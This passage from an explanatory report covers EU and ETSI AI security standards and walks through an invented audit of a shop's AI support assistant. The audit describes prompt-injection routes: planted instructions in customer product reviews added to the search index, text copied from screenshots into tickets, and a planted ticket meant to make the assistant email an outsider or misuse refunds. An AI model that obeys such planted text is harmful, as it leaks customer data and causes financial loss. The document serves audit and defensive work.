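ETSI's standard for AI security, EN 304 223, is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its wording separates what a company "shall" do to conform from what it "should" do, which is only a recommendation. Clause 5.1.3 covers threats:

| The company shall | The company should |
|---|---|
| Analyse threats and manage the security risks | Review and update the threat model regularly |
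| Address the risks that arise whenever someone adds or changes a setting | Cover AI attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
| Manage the risk from functions the product doesn't need, such as image input in a product that uses only text | Get assurance that outside companies can handle the risks they are responsible for |
| Tell users about threats that the developer can't resolve | Include the possible effects and what users can do about them |

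Model inversion means working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs. The standard's introduction mentions prompt injection, but the clause's examples don't, so a provider that used those examples as a checklist would leave out prompt injection, which much of the shop's document is about.

Other clauses relevant to an auditor require developers to keep an audit trail for the system, and they limit the system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. They also recommend that developers log changes to system prompts and use independent security testers.

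A companion guide, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to wired-gov, so a provider should look for the latest version before planning an assessment.

For high-risk systems, Europe's standards bodies are drafting a separate standard, prEN 18282, to support Article 15(5). The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, puts the work in this order:

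1. Determine the circumstances: the system's purpose, its assets and where it operates.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats.
4. Determine which risks are relevant, and decide which to accept.
5. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack.
6. Test them against acceptance criteria.
7. Document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests.

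A team that follows this report's method will list threats before vulnerabilities, but it can reuse most of its entries. The draft also has a clause on what testers assume the attacker knows, and another on which events in a system's life call for new tests. Only one clause deals specifically with threats to generative models, so the provider of a chatbot or an agent would need to add detail from other sources.

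Under the draft, providers that can't reasonably use a particular technique could choose another if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. An auditor would then have to judge the justification, which is harder than checking whether a control exists.

According to its own text, the draft may change and readers must not call it a European Standard. Comments in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. Even then, a provider that follows the standard will gain a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

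This is how these documents affect the shop:

| Document | Status | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 15(5) | Binding law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | None while the assistant only handles orders and support questions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law, with audits from 2028 | None directly, though it may cover the model's supplier |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Applies if a contract requires it |
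| prEN 18282 | Draft | None yet |
| Common Criteria | Voluntary scheme | Applies if a buyer requires it |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Voluntary guidance | A likely guide for an auditor the shop hires |

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. The AI Standards Hub expects organisations to cite EN 304 223 in their procurement and supplier requirements, so a small provider may first hear of it from a customer.

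### A sample audit of the support assistant

Suppose it is March 2027 and the shop has built the controls it planned. A payment company wants an independent audit before it renews the shop's contract. The auditor can't check every entry in the week available, so they sample entries from each part of the threat model. The findings in this example are invented.

#### Comparing the diagram with the running system

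The auditor asks for settings exported from the live system instead of relying on the team to confirm its own diagram. These settings show which tools the server offers the model, what permissions each account has, and which sources the nightly job adds to the search index.

The tools and permissions match the description, but the nightly job has an extra source. In January, the website lead added product reviews so that the assistant could answer questions about sizes. Any customer can write a review, so a stranger's text can once again reach everyone who uses the assistant.

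The auditor writes, "The search index includes product reviews, which the system description omits. No entry covers planted instructions or false facts in a review." The shop's ratings for injection and poisoning are unreliable until it removes the reviews from the index or writes the missing entries.

#### Challenging an exclusion

The auditor next picks an exclusion that would matter if it were wrong. The shop excluded prompt injection through images because the chat accepts only text and the nightly job ignores attachments.

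To check this, the auditor emails a ticket from a test account and attaches a screenshot containing an invented phrase. The next day, they search for the phrase from the same account and find it. The nightly job ignored the attachment, as the threat model claims, but the ticket software's vendor had added a feature that copies text from images into the ticket.

In this finding, the auditor wrote, "The stated fact is true but no longer rules out the attack. The list of changes that would reopen the exclusion doesn't include updates to the ticket software." If the auditor had read only the nightly job's code, they would have approved the exclusion.

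#### Tracing a threat to its test result

For the trace, the auditor chooses the row about planted tickets that make the assistant email an outsider. According to that row, server build 212 passed a test of 24 prepared email calls.

The auditor asks for the original test log and checks that its date and build number match the row. The auditor then watches the shop repeat the test on the current build, 241, and adds three more calls, including one with two addresses in a single field. The server blocks every message to an outside address.

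The auditor records, "Supported for email on build 241, in 27 of 27 calls." Results like this belong in the report too, because without them a reader couldn't tell whether the auditor had tested the control or skipped it.

#### Checking dates against releases

The auditor then puts the shop's release log beside the dates in the threat model:

| Date | What happened | What the threat model records |
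|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026 | The shop reviews its limits on refunds | The shop accepts a possible loss of 8,000 dollars |
| 7 December | The daily refund cap rises from 2,000 to 15,000 dollars for Christmas | Nothing |
| 12 January 2027 | An attacker gets past the ticket filter and manipulates the assistant in six of 40 scenarios | A pass, with a limit of six |
| 2 February | A new model version goes live | "Needs review", but no new test |

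Nobody lowered the cap after Christmas. An attack that began after Friday's check and ran until Monday morning could now take $60,000 (4 × $15,000), and nobody has accepted a loss of that size. The shop's script for spotting outdated results missed the change because it compares permissions but not the refund tool's limits.

The version history also shows that the limit for the filter test was four scenarios until 13 January, the day after the test, when somebody changed it to fit the result. The finding reads: "The filter failed the criterion in force on the day of the test, and nobody has tested it with the current model. The accepted refund loss is out of date."

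Audit results become outdated in the same way. ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, ongoing assessment. But automation can't easily replace a person who notices that a pass mark changed overnight.

#### Interviewing an owner

Last, the auditor interviews the payments lead, who owns the refund limits. The shop's estimate of its possible loss relies on this person doing a check every working day, so the auditor asks to see the most recent check and asks who does it during holidays.

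Nobody checks the daily total when the payments lead is away. The lead checked it on Friday 12 February, went on holiday and next checked it on Monday 1 March. An attack over those 18 calendar days could have taken 36,000 dollars, even under the old cap of 2,000 dollars a day. The auditor's finding is "The daily check has no deputy, so the estimated loss is too low."

The auditor would have learned much less by asking, "Do you check refunds daily?" The payments lead could have answered yes in good faith. Kressel and colleagues' framework includes sets of interview questions and answers, which could help an auditor who is new to AI systems.

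After the audit, the shop has to deal with each finding. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that each one has a written plan with an owner, dates, current status and evidence of completion, and that the company verified each fix after deploying it. For the image finding, the shop could resend the same screenshot and confirm that the search no longer returns the phrase.

### A provider can narrow its own audit

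An audit that starts from the provider's threat model also misses whatever the threat model leaves out. The shop might describe the product as a chat window and a search index, and list the refund tool under a separate payment system. The auditor could then confirm every statement in the document and issue a clean report without testing a refund.

Common Criteria (2022) lets evaluators examine only part of a product, but the developer's Security Target must clearly outline what is included, and nobody should present an evaluation of one part as covering the whole. The developer may also limit the evaluation to certain settings, in which case a customer who switches on another option is using a configuration that no evaluator has examined.

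Assumptions can narrow an audit in ways that are harder to notice. If the shop assumes that "support staff never index untrusted documents", that one sentence removes a whole group of threats. An auditor should ask what makes each assumption true, and treat it as untested if nobody can say.

The most common reply is to compare the threat model with outside catalogues. If the shop had left out tool-use abuse, an auditor could find the omission within minutes by checking OWASP's lists. Catalogues are less useful when an exclusion seems plausible, and they can't reveal a component that the shop never mentioned, such as the product reviews in the search index.

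Comparing the document with the live system reveals components that the document omits, so it is worth doing early. An auditor can also write a short list of threats after seeing the product but before opening the threat model. This departs slightly from the custom of reading the document first, but reading a long, tidy list of threats makes it harder to think of ones that are missing.

Buyers can decide part of what a provider's threat model must cover. Under Common Criteria, a group of customers can write a Protection Profile, a set of security requirements for a type of product, and a developer can then show that its Security Target conforms to it. Similarly, a marketplace could require its shops to have threat model entries for planted instructions, repeated payments and access to strangers' orders for every assistant that can issue refunds.

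None of these replies helps if the contract forbids the auditor from looking beyond the agreed scope. The auditor can then only state the limit prominently or refuse the job. In the shop's case, the auditor should say on the first page of the report that the audit did not cover refunds, since few of the payment company's staff will read as far as an appendix.

### What to show auditors, customers and the public

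A complete threat model would be useful to an attacker. It lists what the shop has failed to fix, how many attempts its monitoring allows and which refunds nobody reviews. The audit report would be even more useful, because it describes newly confirmed weaknesses.

The shop's refund limits work even if an attacker knows them. But an attacker who reads that nobody watches refunds during a certain fortnight can time an attack for it, so the shop has good reason to withhold findings until it has dealt with them.

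Auditors need to see these details all the same. Gomez and colleagues describe the tension for companies that build the most advanced models: access to technical information, such as logs and code, allows better assurance but increases the security risk. Using the company's own auditors exposes less to outsiders but raises more doubts about independence. Their options for managing access include:

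- Tiered access, in which the sensitivity of the material determines who may see it.
- A clean room, a controlled environment where an auditor can examine material without taking it away.
- Limits on how long the access lasts and how much an auditor can retrieve.

The shop needs only a modest version of this. The auditor can run tests with invented customers and inspect the logs on the shop's own computers, and their access can end when the week does. They rarely need real customers' tickets.

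Customers don't need the full report, but complete silence would conflict with ETSI's standard, under which companies shall tell users about threats they can't resolve. A public summary can do this without giving instructions to attackers. Once it has fixed the findings, the shop could publish the following:

"In March 2027, an independent auditor examined our support assistant, including its search, emails and refunds. The audit did not cover our payment provider or the training of the language model. The auditor checked a sample of our protections against planted instructions, false information, misuse of refunds and data leaks, and found several problems, which we have fixed. The assistant can still give wrong answers, so we recommend checking our returns policy on the help pages."

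This tells a customer what the audit covered, when it happened and what to be careful about. It leaves out the refund thresholds, the filter's success rate and the names of staff. The payment company needs more to decide whether to renew the contract, so the shop can show it the full findings under a confidentiality agreement.

The shop writes the summary, so it could make a poor result look good. "Several problems" might mean two minor omissions or a flaw that exposes every customer's address. The auditor should therefore approve the wording before publication, and the contract should let them object publicly if the shop later changes it.
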